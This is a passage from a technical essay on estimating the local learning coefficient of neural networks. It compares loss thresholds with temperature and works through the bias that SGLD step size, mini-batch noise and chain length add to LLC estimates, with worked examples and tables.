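For a large network, this soft threshold is almost as sharp as a hard one. If the power law holds, the standard deviation of the sampled excess loss is its mean divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, or about 3% of the mean when $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Weights drawn uniformly from below a hard threshold $\tau$ also mostly have excess losses close to $\tau$, with an average of $\tau\lambda/(\lambda+1)$, or 99.9% of $\tau$ for the same $\lambda$.

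Since $tV'(t) = \lambda(t)V(t)$, the estimate has an exact expression in terms of the local exponents:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\int \lambda(t)\,V(t)\,e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}{\int V(t)\,e^{-n\beta t}\,dt}.$$

A perfect sampler therefore returns a weighted average of $\lambda(t)$. The identity still holds with the Gaussian pull included if $V(t)$ is the region's probability under the prior instead of its ordinary volume.

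### One minimum with two exponents

When $\lambda(\tau)$ is not constant, the answer depends on which losses receive the weight. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 paper on reverse-engineering networks, illustrates this with a loss in a single weight, $w^4 + \delta w^2$ with $\delta$ small (it writes $\delta$ as $c^2$). The region below $\tau$ is an interval of length $2w$, where $w$ is the point at which the loss equals $\tau$. Differentiating gives

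$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{w}\frac{dw}{d\tau} = \frac{w^4+\delta w^2}{w\,(4w^3+2\delta w)} = \frac{w^2+\delta}{4w^2+2\delta}.$$

Take $\delta = 0.01$. At $\tau = 10^{-6}$ the edge of the region is at $w \approx 0.01$, the quadratic term dominates, and the local exponent is 0.495. At $\tau = 10^{-2}$ the edge is at $w \approx 0.31$, the quartic term dominates, and the exponent is 0.262. The changeover comes at losses around $\delta^2 = 10^{-4}$, where the exponent is 0.36. Temperature produces the same change, somewhat blurred:

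| $n\beta$ | Exact $\hat\lambda$, no pull | Average excess loss | $\lambda(\tau)$ at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.259 | 0.0086 | 0.263 |
| 1,000 | 0.297 | 0.00030 | 0.320 |
| 72,400 | 0.444 | 0.0000061 | 0.474 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.493 | 0.00000049 | 0.498 |

The estimate is lower than the local exponent because it also averages over higher losses, where the exponent is smaller. With only one weight, the average covers a wide range of losses.

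The LLC of this minimum is one half, since the curvature at $w = 0$ is positive, but an estimate near one quarter accurately describes the loss at an excess of 0.01. Adjusting the pull could not remove this difference, because the example has none. Extrapolating to infinite $n\beta$ doesn't help much either, because a line through the first two rows against $1/\log(n\beta)$ has an intercept of 0.33, which matches neither exponent.

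### When a higher threshold merges two basins

Raising the threshold changed the shape of a single region in the last example, but it can also join separate regions. Suppose a network has ten weights, $w^*$ lies at the bottom of a quadratic well, and losses are measured relative to the loss at $w^*$. A second quadratic well is four times as wide along every axis and has a minimum loss of 0.01. The lowest point on the ridge between the wells has a loss of 0.02. At thresholds below 0.02, the connected region around $w^*$ includes only the first well. Just above 0.02, it also includes the second well, whose volume at that threshold is about 33,000 times as large.

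Changing the temperature does not produce this jump, because with no pull the tempered posterior covers both wells at every temperature. The proportions depend on the wells' widths and floors and hardly at all on the ridge. Both wells have an exponent of 5, so the estimate is $5 + 0.01\,n\beta\,p$, where $p$ is the share of samples in the second well. A perfect sampler returns 5.3 at $n\beta = 30$, 14.8 at $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and 5.0 at $n\beta = 3{,}000$. The 14.8 is nearly three times the largest LLC that ten weights allow, because it includes the difference in height between the floors. The 5.3 is close to the exponent of 5, even though almost every sample comes from the second well.

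At $n\beta = 1{,}000$, however, a real chain of ordinary length would most likely stay in the first well and return about 5, because the probability density on the ridge is $e^{-20}$ of its value at $w^*$. That is the local answer the user wanted, but the chain gets it only because it fails to sample its target distribution. At $n\beta = 30$ the factor is $e^{-0.6}$, so the chain can cross the ridge easily. A strong enough pull toward $w^*$ would suppress the second well by design, but it would also drop shallow directions from the count.

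### What temperature might make visible in text

In a language model, the small terms in the loss include rare patterns in the text. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) develops a theory of how temperature determines which of these patterns matter. It arranges the probabilities of each continuation after each context as a linear map and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the map into patterns, or modes, ranked by size. The simplest kind of mode is a pair of tokens in which the second always follows the first and never follows anything else. Its size is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping all modes below a cut-off size gives an "effective" distribution, a coarser version of the language.

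Their main theorem compares two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise, one using the true distribution and one the effective distribution. Suppose that throughout the sampled region the substitution changes the gradient of the loss by less than $A$ and the loss itself by less than $B$. With a constant step size and enough data, the two LLC estimates then differ, with high probability, by at most about

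$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/n\beta - M} + 2n\beta B,$$

where $Q$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can. The inverse temperature multiplies both terms. Keeping the bound fixed while raising $n\beta$ requires smaller $A$ and $B$, hence a cut-off that retains more modes. Chen and Murfet accordingly describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial".

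Suppose a perturbation makes the model forget a token pair and predict uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which raises the loss on that pair by roughly 10.8. If the pair makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, the average loss rises by $10.8p$, and the posterior strongly suppresses the perturbation only if $10.8\,p\,n\beta$ is above about 1. The pair therefore has to account for about one prediction in 110 at $n\beta = 10$, but only about one in 780,000 at $n\beta = 72{,}400$.

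The theorem gives only an upper bound on the difference, so it can show that an estimate misses small modes, but not that a colder chain picks them up. The proof also needs large mini-batches, which Chen and Murfet call a weakness, and it requires $M < \gamma/n\beta$. Recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, so $M$ has to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measured curvatures for large transformers, and the one figure they cite, for a small image network, is 150.

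The condition $M < \gamma/n\beta$ means that the pull outweighs the loss in every direction, because $M$ is at least as large as every curvature in the region. By the effective-dimension formula for a quadratic bowl, each direction then contributes less than half of its full value to $\hat\lambda$. The theorem therefore applies where $\hat\lambda$ is a poor estimate of the LLC of either distribution.

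Chen and Murfet decompose counts from the Pile, a large collection of English text. One prominent mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to a following "to", and another links opening brackets to closing ones. These results show that text has modes of very different sizes, but they don't show that an LLC estimate responds to a mode as the temperature changes. Chen and Murfet note that work on transformers has hardly studied the effect of varying $\beta$, except to choose settings.

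Informal experiments on smaller models varied the temperature. Experimenters trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and modular multiplication and recorded the loss on each input along an SGLD chain. At high temperature, the average rise in loss showed no strong pattern across the multiplication table. As the temperature fell, the inputs with the smallest rises formed spirals that corresponded to particular answers. The groups of inputs whose losses moved together also changed with temperature. Such groupings call for caution because the same technique showed tight groups by label in an image classifier that had not yet learned anything. The experimenters attributed those groups to random noise favouring some labels at each step.

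### Measuring the volume directly

Other methods fix the cut-off explicitly and estimate the volume inside it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) mostly uses a cut-off in KL divergence instead of loss. The KL divergence measures how far a network's output probabilities depart from those of the trained network, averaged over inputs. It is zero at $w^*$ by definition, so the method does not require $w^*$ to be a minimum of the loss. A KL cut-off is also stricter than a loss cut-off because it excludes weights that give different answers with equally good loss.

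The method picks a random direction from $w^*$ and uses bisection to find the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches the cut-off. With $d$ weights, the volume is a known constant times the average of $r^d$ over directions. A few directions with exceptionally large $r$ dominate this average, and a plain random sample will almost surely miss them, which makes the estimate too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour flatter directions, identified using the Adam optimiser's running gradient statistics, and correct for the resulting bias. They also weight volume by the distribution used to initialise the network, so the result is the probability that a random initialisation lands in the region. For Pythia 31M, with a cut-off of 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence), this probability is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

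The region consists of the points that a straight line from $w^*$ can reach without the loss rising above the cut-off, which makes it smaller than the connected region of the two-well example. In the toy network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the points $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ lie on the same curve of zero loss, but the loss rises to about 2 on the straight line between them. A method based on straight lines would leave out most of that curve at any low cut-off, although SGLD could in principle follow it.

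When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cut-off on Pythia, the volume roughly followed a power law with exponent $d/2$, as it would for a quadratic bowl. Each tenfold rise in the cut-off therefore enlarged the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. An image network, ConvNeXt, behaved similarly between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ nats. But the correction for flat directions began to fail at 10 nats on Pythia, a divergence large enough to essentially destroy the model's predictions, and at a lower cut-off on ConvNeXt. At $10^{-6}$ nats, the measured volume of one ConvNeXt network dropped suddenly because the bisection had reached the limits of floating-point precision.

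An exponent of $d/2$ is surprising because LLC estimates for networks are normally well below that. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence is less degenerate than the loss, or that their Gaussian weighting hides the flat directions. The sampling method could also produce this exponent. If the divergence is quadratic along each sampled line, $r$ is proportional to the square root of the cut-off, so every sampled $r^d$ scales with exponent $d/2$ even if most of the curvatures are zero, unless the Gaussian weighting changes the scaling. A finite sample of directions will therefore give $d/2$ whether or not the minimum is degenerate, so this result isn't good evidence against the lower LLC estimates.

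The ranking of networks by volume may depend less on the cut-off than the exponent does. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary ConvNeXt with a "poisoned" one, trained to do badly on held-out images while still fitting the training set. The poisoned network had the smaller volume at a cut-off of 0.01 nats. Two networks keep the same order at every cut-off if their volumes follow power laws with the same exponent, because the difference between their log volumes is then constant. If the exponents differ, the order can reverse.

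SGLD could serve as a check, as Scherlis and Belrose propose. The estimate is minus the slope of $\log Z$ against $\log(n\beta)$, so

$$\log\frac{Z(s_1)}{Z(s_2)} = \int_{s_1}^{s_2}\hat\lambda\;d\log(n\beta).$$

Estimates at a series of temperatures from $s_1$ to $s_2$ can be combined to give the ratio of the soft volumes at those two temperatures. A single estimate gives only the slope of the soft-volume curve at one temperature.

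Another approach is to fix the distance and measure how much low-loss volume remains there. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (Bae and Jeong, 2026) does this for networks of about 2,500 weights trained on 512 examples. It starts with a hard definition that counts only weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. This strict count would separate weight vectors that are otherwise much alike, so for the actual networks the paper uses a soft definition that counts each point in proportion to $e^{-100L}$, where $L$ includes a small penalty on large weights. A sequential Monte Carlo sampler then estimates the average of this factor over all directions at each distance.

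The logarithm of that average fell most steeply over an inner range of distances and levelled off further out. Near the trained weights, it fell more for datasets in which examples with different labels lay closer together, while further away the slopes were nearly the same for all datasets. Bae and Jeong conclude that no single measure of local flatness can summarise the neighbourhood. Their curve shows the effect of varying the distance, which is controlled mainly by $\gamma$ in SGLD. This suggests that comparisons between networks may depend on the chosen distance as well as on the loss.

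### A limit or a scale?

Researchers disagree about which quantity an LLC estimate should target. Some hold that the only correct target is the exponent in the limit of small thresholds. Hitchcock and Hoogland adopt this position for their benchmark, in which they judge samplers by whether they recover the exactly known LLC of deep linear networks. Theorems support the use of this limit, which does not depend on a user's choice of $\tau$ or $n\beta$.

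The limiting exponent is also independent of the coordinates, unlike exponents at a finite scale. For example, the smooth, invertible change of coordinates $y = w\sqrt{w^2+\delta}$ turns the loss $w^4 + \delta w^2$ into $y^2$, which has exponent one half at every threshold. The exponent of 0.26 at $\tau = 0.01$ therefore depends on both the loss and the choice to measure volume in $w$.

A defender of finite scales can reply that the original weights are not an arbitrary choice, because training moves those weights and SGLD adds its noise to them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues for a finite scale because training stops after finitely many steps, so the final weights amount to an algorithm plus noise. The relevant region is then where the loss stays below the noise. The paper keeps the threshold finite in the definition of the learning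 coefficient, calls twice the result the effective parameter count, and advises researchers to choose the threshold to suit their question. It has in mind a behavioural loss, which measures departures from the trained network's own outputs. Scherlis and Belrose also want the volume over the full range of cut-offs.

The stronger argument for a finite scale is that the limit can depend on terms too small to matter. Suppose a thousand weights have no effect on the loss, and we add a penalty of $10^{-9}w^2$ for each. The network behaves as before, but the LLC rises by 500. At $n\beta = 72{,}400$ and $\gamma = 1$, a perfectly sampled estimate rises by only about 0.07.

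Real networks can have exact degeneracies, although people sometimes claim that they have none, which would make the limit $d/2$ everywhere. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels were never used in their set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels had exactly no effect on the loss for that dataset. The trade-off between $a$ and $b$ in the toy network is also exact, and holds for any data. Adding a penalty on the weights to the loss would remove both degeneracies.

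In singular learning theory, the loss scale depends on the size of the dataset. At Watanabe's temperature, the typical excess loss with $n$ training examples is $\lambda\log n/n$, which shrinks to zero only as $n$ grows without limit. That limit is the right target for comparing Bayesian models on ever more data. A finite scale is more natural for studying which parts of a trained network a perturbation would damage, provided that researchers report the scale they used.

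The choice of scale also affects how to grade a sampler. A perfect sampler at finite $n\beta$ can look inaccurate when scored against the limiting LLC, because the score combines the sampler's error with the distance from the limit. Sweeping the temperature only partly separates the two. In the $w^4 + 0.01w^2$ example, raising $n\beta$ from 1 to 30 moves the exact estimate only from 0.252 to 0.259. One quarter is the correct exponent for excess losses between about 0.01 and 0.25, but it is half the limiting value.

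## What errors come from the step size, mini-batches and short chains?

Elliott and colleagues expect a constant step size to bias the LLC estimate, and list the size of the bias as an open problem. For a quadratic loss, a short calculation gives the exact bias, and the same method covers the errors from mini-batches and short chains.

### A finite step spreads the samples too far

Along one direction $u$ of a quadratic bowl, with curvature $h$, exact samples have variance $1/H$, where $H = n\beta h + \gamma$ is the total curvature. With exact gradients, an SGLD step is

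$$u \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{\epsilon H}{2}\right)u + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi.$$

Each step multiplies the variance of $u$ by $(1-\epsilon H/2)^2$ and then adds $\epsilon$. The variance $V$ stops changing when $V = (1-\epsilon H/2)^2V + \epsilon$, which gives

$$V = \frac{1}{H\left(1 - \epsilon H/4\right)}.$$

The variance is therefore too large by the factor $1/(1-\epsilon H/4)$. In SGLD, the gradient counteracts the noise only at the next step, whereas in the continuous process it does so as soon as the noise moves the weights. The excess is 1% at $\epsilon H = 0.04$ and 33% at $\epsilon H = 1$, and the variance becomes infinite at the stability limit, $\epsilon H = 4$. With larger steps, the chain overshoots the minimum by more than its previous distance from it, and diverges.

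Under perfect sampling, this direction contributes $\tfrac12n\beta h/H$ to the LLC estimate. A finite step multiplies that contribution by the same factor, so nearly all of the error comes from the steepest directions.

Cai tested the formula on the loss $u^2$ at $n\beta = 10{,}000$, with exact gradients and chains of 100,000 steps. The paper's step size $\eta$ is $\epsilon/2$ in the convention used here. A perfect sampler would return almost exactly 0.5. At $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, where $\epsilon H/4 = 0.05$, the formula predicts 0.526, and five runs averaged 0.5275 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Doubling the step raises the prediction to 0.556, and the runs averaged 0.555 with a standard deviation of 0.004. At both step sizes, the average differs from 0.5 by more than four times the standard deviation.

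The alternative estimate, $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the sampled losses, is affected more because the factor enters it squared. The predictions are 0.554 and 0.617, and Cai measured 0.576 and 0.631, with larger scatter. A finite step therefore makes the two estimates differ even when neither still changes with temperature.

### Mini-batches add noise of their own

If the gradients of single examples vary along this direction with variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples has an error of variance $\sigma^2/B$. The update multiplies that error by $\epsilon n\beta/2$, which adds $\epsilon^2(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4B$ to the variance at every step. The stationary variance becomes

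$$V = \frac{1 + \epsilon(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4B}{H\left(1-\epsilon H/4\right)}.$$

Both errors spread the samples further. To compare them we need $\sigma^2$, and in one important case we know it. If the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer, and the network's probabilities match those of the data, then $\sigma^2 = h$ at $w^*$. This is the standard identity between the two forms of the Fisher information. When the pull is weak, the extra term in the numerator is then

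$$\frac{\epsilon H}{4}\cdot\frac{n\beta}{B},$$

so batch noise does more damage than the finite step whenever $n\beta$ exceeds the batch size.

The deep linear runs of Lau and colleagues used $n\beta \approx 72{,}400$ and $B = 500$, a ratio of 145. At their step size of $5\times10^{-8}$, a direction of curvature 1 would contribute 0.5005 to the estimate if the gradients were exact. With batch noise of the size just given, it would contribute 0.57, and a direction of curvature 10 would contribute 1.17, more than twice the correct amount. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sampled around small transformers at $n\beta = 30$ with batches of 1,024, a ratio of 0.03, so batch noise is a minor concern there.

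The noise also vanishes at $w^*$ if the network fits every example perfectly, because each example's gradient, and therefore $\sigma^2$, is zero there. This matters when interpreting the comparison of SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024). MALA uses full gradients and accepts or rejects each step to correct for the finite step size. The test network had two hidden layers of 20 units, the datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD used batches of 32. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

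However, Furman and Lau generated the labels with the network itself, so the gradient noise was zero at the starting point. Their result is good evidence that the step size was small enough, but we can't learn much from it about the noise around a network that fits its data imperfectly, as a language model always does.

Even in the favourable case, batches differ in curvature as well as in slope, which leaves some noise that grows with the distance from $w^*$. If single-example curvatures have mean $h$ and variance $s^2$, and the pull is weak, the factor $1-\epsilon H/4$ becomes $1 - (\epsilon H/4)(1 + s^2/Bh^2)$. The chain's variance therefore becomes infinite at a smaller step size than it would with full gradients. This correction matters when a few examples in a large dataset account for most of the curvature.

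### Why more data can make SGLD worse

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied sampling from the ordinary posterior, where $n\beta = n$, as the dataset grows. They kept the batch size fixed and made the step size proportional to $1/n$, which they describe as the usual practice. Their theorems assume that each example's loss is convex and that the total curvature grows in proportion to $n$ in every direction.

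Under these assumptions, the posterior narrows as $n$ grows, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Brosse and colleagues proved that SGLD instead converges to a distribution whose covariance stays above a positive constant however large $n$ becomes. As $n$ grows, this distribution approaches that of stochastic gradient descent, which is the same update without the injected noise. The chain converges quickly, so a longer run would not reveal the problem.

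This follows from the formula for one direction. When $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/n$, $\epsilon H/4$ stays fixed while $n\beta/B = n/B$ grows. Suppose $\epsilon H/4 = 0.01$, which seems safe, the batch size is 500, and $\sigma^2 = h$. At a million examples, the chain's variance is about 21 times the correct value, so that direction would add 10.6 to an LLC estimate instead of 0.5.

Brosse and colleagues simulated a two-parameter logistic regression with $n$ from 100 to 100,000. The distance between the average sample and the best parameter fell as $1/n$ for Langevin sampling with full gradients, but levelled off for SGLD. On a forest-cover dataset, SGLD and plain gradient descent gave very similar test losses at large $n$.

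LLC estimation uses a different temperature from this setting. If $n\beta = n/\log n$, the ratio $n\beta/B$ grows with $n$ almost as fast as in the theorem, but if $n\beta$ is fixed at 30, the ratio doesn't grow, so a larger dataset does no harm.

### Reducing the two errors

Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the batch-noise term. At $n\beta = n$ the term is proportional to $\epsilon n^2/B$, so $\epsilon/B$ must shrink like $1/n^2$ to keep it constant as $n$ grows. Brosse and colleagues derive the same condition from general bounds, and find that the total computation is then proportional to $n$ (up to logarithms) for any combination of smaller steps and larger batches that meets it.

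Control variates require less computation. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient of the same batch at the current weights and at $w^*$, and uses the difference. If $w^*$ is not an exact minimum, the sampler also adds back the full gradient at $w^*$, which is computed only once. The noise shared by the two batch gradients cancels, leaving only the noise that grows with distance from $w^*$. Brosse and colleagues show that this version is comparable in accuracy to full-gradient Langevin sampling, while the computation per step doesn't depend on $n$.

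Control variates seem well suited to a chain that stays close to $w^*$, and they only double the number of gradients per step. However, the theory covers only convex losses, and its bound on the extra error contains the squared ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is enormous for a network with nearly flat directions. Control variates also leave the finite-step factor $1/(1-\epsilon H/4)$ in place. The remaining distance from the posterior is guaranteed to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, but the posterior's own width shrinks at the same rate, so the relative error in the width, which an LLC estimate depends on, need not shrink.

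*Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) separates the leading bias of SGLD into two parts, one due to gradient noise and one due to the finite step. The finite-step part remains at every batch size, so removing it requires a different update. The paper's sampler eliminates this part at leading order by adapting the Leimkuhler–Matthews integrator, a known full-gradient method, to mini-batches.

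In the full-gradient method, each step uses the average of two successive noise vectors, $\tfrac12(\xi_k + \xi_{k+1})$, in place of a single fresh one. In the quadratic direction, averaging halves the variance of the noise, but successive steps now share a noise vector. Writing $r = 1-\epsilon H/2$, the condition for a steady variance is

$$V = r^2V + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon r}{2},$$

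whose solution is exactly $1/H$ at any stable step size. Gradient noise from mini-batches would still widen the distribution.

Another option is to inject less noise, because the mini-batches already supply some. Normal Computing's *posteriors* library lets the user subtract an estimate of the gradient noise from the injected noise. The estimate is a single number for all weights, so the correction can't be right in every direction if the gradient noise differs between directions. In *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues propose a random walk in which batch noise affects only the correlations between the movements of different weights, not the variance of each weight's movement. They report that it is less sensitive to batch size than SGLD.

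### A short chain misses the shallow directions

The stationary variance is what a chain reaches eventually. A chain that starts at $w^*$ has zero variance in every direction at first, and after $T$ steps its variance is

$$V_T = V\left(1 - (1-\epsilon H/2)^{2T}\right) \approx V\left(1 - e^{-\epsilon TH}\right).$$

The approximation holds for small $\epsilon H$. The variance along a direction reaches 63% of its final value when $\epsilon TH = 1$ and 95% when $\epsilon TH = 3$. The chain has barely started to spread along directions with $H$ well below $1/\epsilon T$. A finite chain therefore has a curvature cutoff near $1/\epsilon T$, in addition to the cutoff at $\gamma/n\beta$ that a perfect sampler would have.

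Carroll and colleagues used $\epsilon = 5\times10^{-5}$, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. This gives $\epsilon T = 0.2$, which puts the cutoff at $H = 5$, or a loss curvature of about 0.17. They set a cutoff of about 0.0003 through the pull, $\gamma/n\beta$. They don't calculate the cutoff from $\epsilon T$, and that calculation would be exact only if the loss were quadratic.

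The table shows how much a single direction contributes to the LLC estimate at these settings. The last column averages over the 1,500 steps that Carroll and colleagues kept, and assumes exact gradients.

| Curvature $h$ | Perfect sampler | SGLD at these settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.484 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.80 |

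The chain is unstable in directions where the curvature is above about 2,700. The estimate is within 5% of the perfect sampler's only for curvatures from roughly 0.6 to 130. Whether this matters depends on how many of the network's directions fall outside that range, which we can't tell from the settings or the estimate.

Along a direction where the loss is nearly flat, the variance over the retained steps averages 0.16, about what a perfect sampler would give with $\gamma = 6$. The nominal pull of $\gamma = 0.01$ is about 600 times weaker and has almost no influence on the run. A direction governed by the pull alone would need $1/\epsilon\gamma$, or two million steps, to reach 63% of its final variance. The same problem affects the settings of Lau and colleagues. With $\epsilon = 5\times10^{-8}$ and 50,000 steps, their chain behaves in flat directions as if $\gamma$ were about 420 instead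 of 1. Their higher $n\beta$ still makes the chain sensitive to much smaller curvatures, down to about 0.006.

A chain's failure to explore a direction that only the pull controls is harmless in a quadratic bowl, where that direction adds almost nothing to the loss, but it can do harm at a degenerate minimum. For the loss $u^2v^2$, the curvature in $v$ is $2u^2$, so a chain that has not moved far in $u$ has not yet sampled the full range of curvatures that the exact average includes.

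The loss is also very unlikely to stay quadratic over the distances these calculations imply. A variance of 0.16 means that a weight free to move would have drifted by about 0.4. By comparison, weights in the 512-input layers of Carroll and colleagues' networks start with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 under the default initialisation they used. Nearly flat directions might become steep further out, in which case the weights would reach their proper spread along them sooner than the quadratic formula predicts.

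Running more chains doesn't correct the shortfall. Suppose a network had 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 and no others that mattered. A perfect sampler would return 498. Each of Carroll and colleagues' chains would return about 192, with a standard deviation between chains of about 8. All eight chains start at the same point and stop at the same time, so they have the same bias and give similar estimates. Random errors in separate directions largely cancel when summed over thousands of directions, but the bias has the same sign in every direction, so it accumulates.

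### Which $\epsilon$, and which $\gamma$?

These calculations depend on how a paper or program defines its step size. Here, the gradient term is multiplied by $\epsilon/2$ and the noise has variance $\epsilon$. The documentation of Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package*, a library for LLC estimation, gives the same update, with a constant step size and the pull $\gamma(w - w^*)$. Carroll and colleagues state the same convention.

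Cai and Brosse and colleagues multiply the gradient by the full step size and give the noise a variance of twice the step size, as Normal Computing's library does. Their step size is therefore $\epsilon/2$. Someone who copies $5\times10^{-5}$ from a paper that reports $\epsilon$ into a program that expects $\epsilon/2$ will run with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$. That doubles the chain's variance along flat directions after a given number of steps, but it also halves the curvature at which the chain becomes unstable.

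Furman and Lau use two step-size conventions in the same paper. Their SGLD update multiplies the gradient by $\epsilon/2$, while their formula for MALA's proposals multiplies it by $\epsilon$.

The pull toward $w^*$ can also be off by a factor of two. Carroll and colleagues define the distribution with $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, but the update they print has only half the pull this requires. Furman and Lau omit the $\tfrac12$ from the distribution but keep the usual pull in the update. The discrepancy can hardly have affected Carroll and colleagues' results, because their chains were too short for either value of $\gamma$ to matter.

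### Steep directions limit the step, shallow ones need the time

The conflict between steep and flat directions, which sets a minimum chain length even at the edge of stability, is harsher when the estimate has to be accurate. To keep the finite-step error below about 5%, $\epsilon$ must be at most $0.2/H_{\max}$, where $H_{\max}$ is the largest total curvature. For a direction with total curvature $H_{\min}$ to reach 95% of its variance, the chain needs $3/\epsilon H_{\min}$ steps. Together these require

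$$T \ge 15\,\frac{H_{\max}}{H_{\min}}.$$

At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, covering curvatures from 0.001 to 100 takes about 1.1 million burn-in steps. Each further tenfold increase in the range of total curvature requires ten times as many steps.

With $\sigma^2 = h$, the combined widening from the step size and batch noise is about $(\epsilon H/4)(1+n\beta/B)$, so the largest acceptable step shrinks by a factor of $1 + n\beta/B$ and the number of steps needed grows by the same factor. The number of steps rises by 3% for Carroll and colleagues' settings, and 146-fold for Lau and colleagues' settings if the gradients are as noisy as this assumes.

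Furman and Lau ran into this conflict when they found that larger models tend to need smaller steps for stability and therefore longer chains, and they recommend tuning the settings separately for each model size. Giving each weight its own step size helps to the extent that the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights.

### Errors of opposite sign can cancel

Finite steps and batch noise make a quadratic direction contribute too much to the estimate, while a short chain started at the minimum makes it contribute too little. Furman and Lau describe the same pattern from experience, with underestimates when the steps are too small and overestimates or numerical failure when they are too large.

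The estimate sums over all directions, so the two errors can offset each other. One example is a bowl with two directions, of curvatures 1,000 and 0.1, whose LLC is 1. The runs below sample it at $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, and each discards the same fraction of its steps as Carroll and colleagues did.

| $\epsilon$ | Steps | From $h = 1{,}000$ | From $h = 0.1$ | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
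| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 4,000 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Perfect sampler | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first run gives the most accurate total, although it gets both directions badly wrong. Doubling the chain length, halving the step size, or doing both makes the total less accurate, so a user who knew the right answer would keep the first setting. On a network with a different mix of curvatures, the same setting could overestimate or underestimate the total by a large factor.

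In a bowl-shaped loss, some step size will produce this kind of agreement. With a fixed number of steps, every direction's contribution to the estimate rises with $\epsilon$. The total grows from almost zero at tiny step sizes to far too large near the stability limit (unless the chain is only a few steps long), so it passes through the correct value in between. A correct estimate at one tuned step size is therefore weak evidence that the chain samples the right distribution.

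There is no such formula for the degenerate loss $u^2v^2$. Cai shows that the derivation fails because the equation for the average of $u^2$ contains the average of $u^2v^4$, a higher moment that the equation does not determine. Cai therefore used simulations, varying the step size with exact gradients, noiseless losses, $n\beta = 10{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.25$ and 100,000 steps. A perfect sampler would return an estimate of 0.43, while the true LLC is 0.5.

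| $\epsilon$ | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-8}$ | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.57 | 0.14 |

From the second row down, the estimates rise with the step size, as they would for a bowl-shaped loss. The top row breaks the pattern because these chains started at $(0.2, 0.2)$, where $n\beta$ times the excess loss is 16, and their steps were so small that they were still descending when the run ended. A short chain underestimates only if it starts at the minimum. From this starting point, descent without any noise would give an average of about 4.2.

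The mean closest to the LLC of 0.5 comes from $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, which Cai labels "Severe Discretization Instability". The curvature in $v$ is $2u^2$, so at this step size the chain is unstable wherever $|u|$ exceeds about 1.4, and the pull allows $u$ a standard deviation of up to 2. The instability shows little in the average loss but more clearly in the estimate based on the variance of the losses, which was 3.1 at the same setting, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between runs.

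## Is the sampler guaranteed to converge on such a landscape?

In a quadratic bowl, each direction evolves separately, so the sampler's error has an exact formula. That derivation fails even for the loss $u^2v^2$. A convergence theorem would instead use general properties of the loss to bound the distance between the chain's distribution after $k$ steps and the tempered posterior. Such theorems exist for Langevin sampling, but even a two-layer linear network violates their assumptions.

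### What the theorems assume

Call the target distribution $\pi$. Its log-density has gradient $\nabla\log\pi(w) = -n\beta\nabla L_n(w) - \gamma(w-w^*)$, and most of the theorems limit how fast this gradient can grow. One common assumption is a global Lipschitz condition, under which some constant $\alpha$ satisfies

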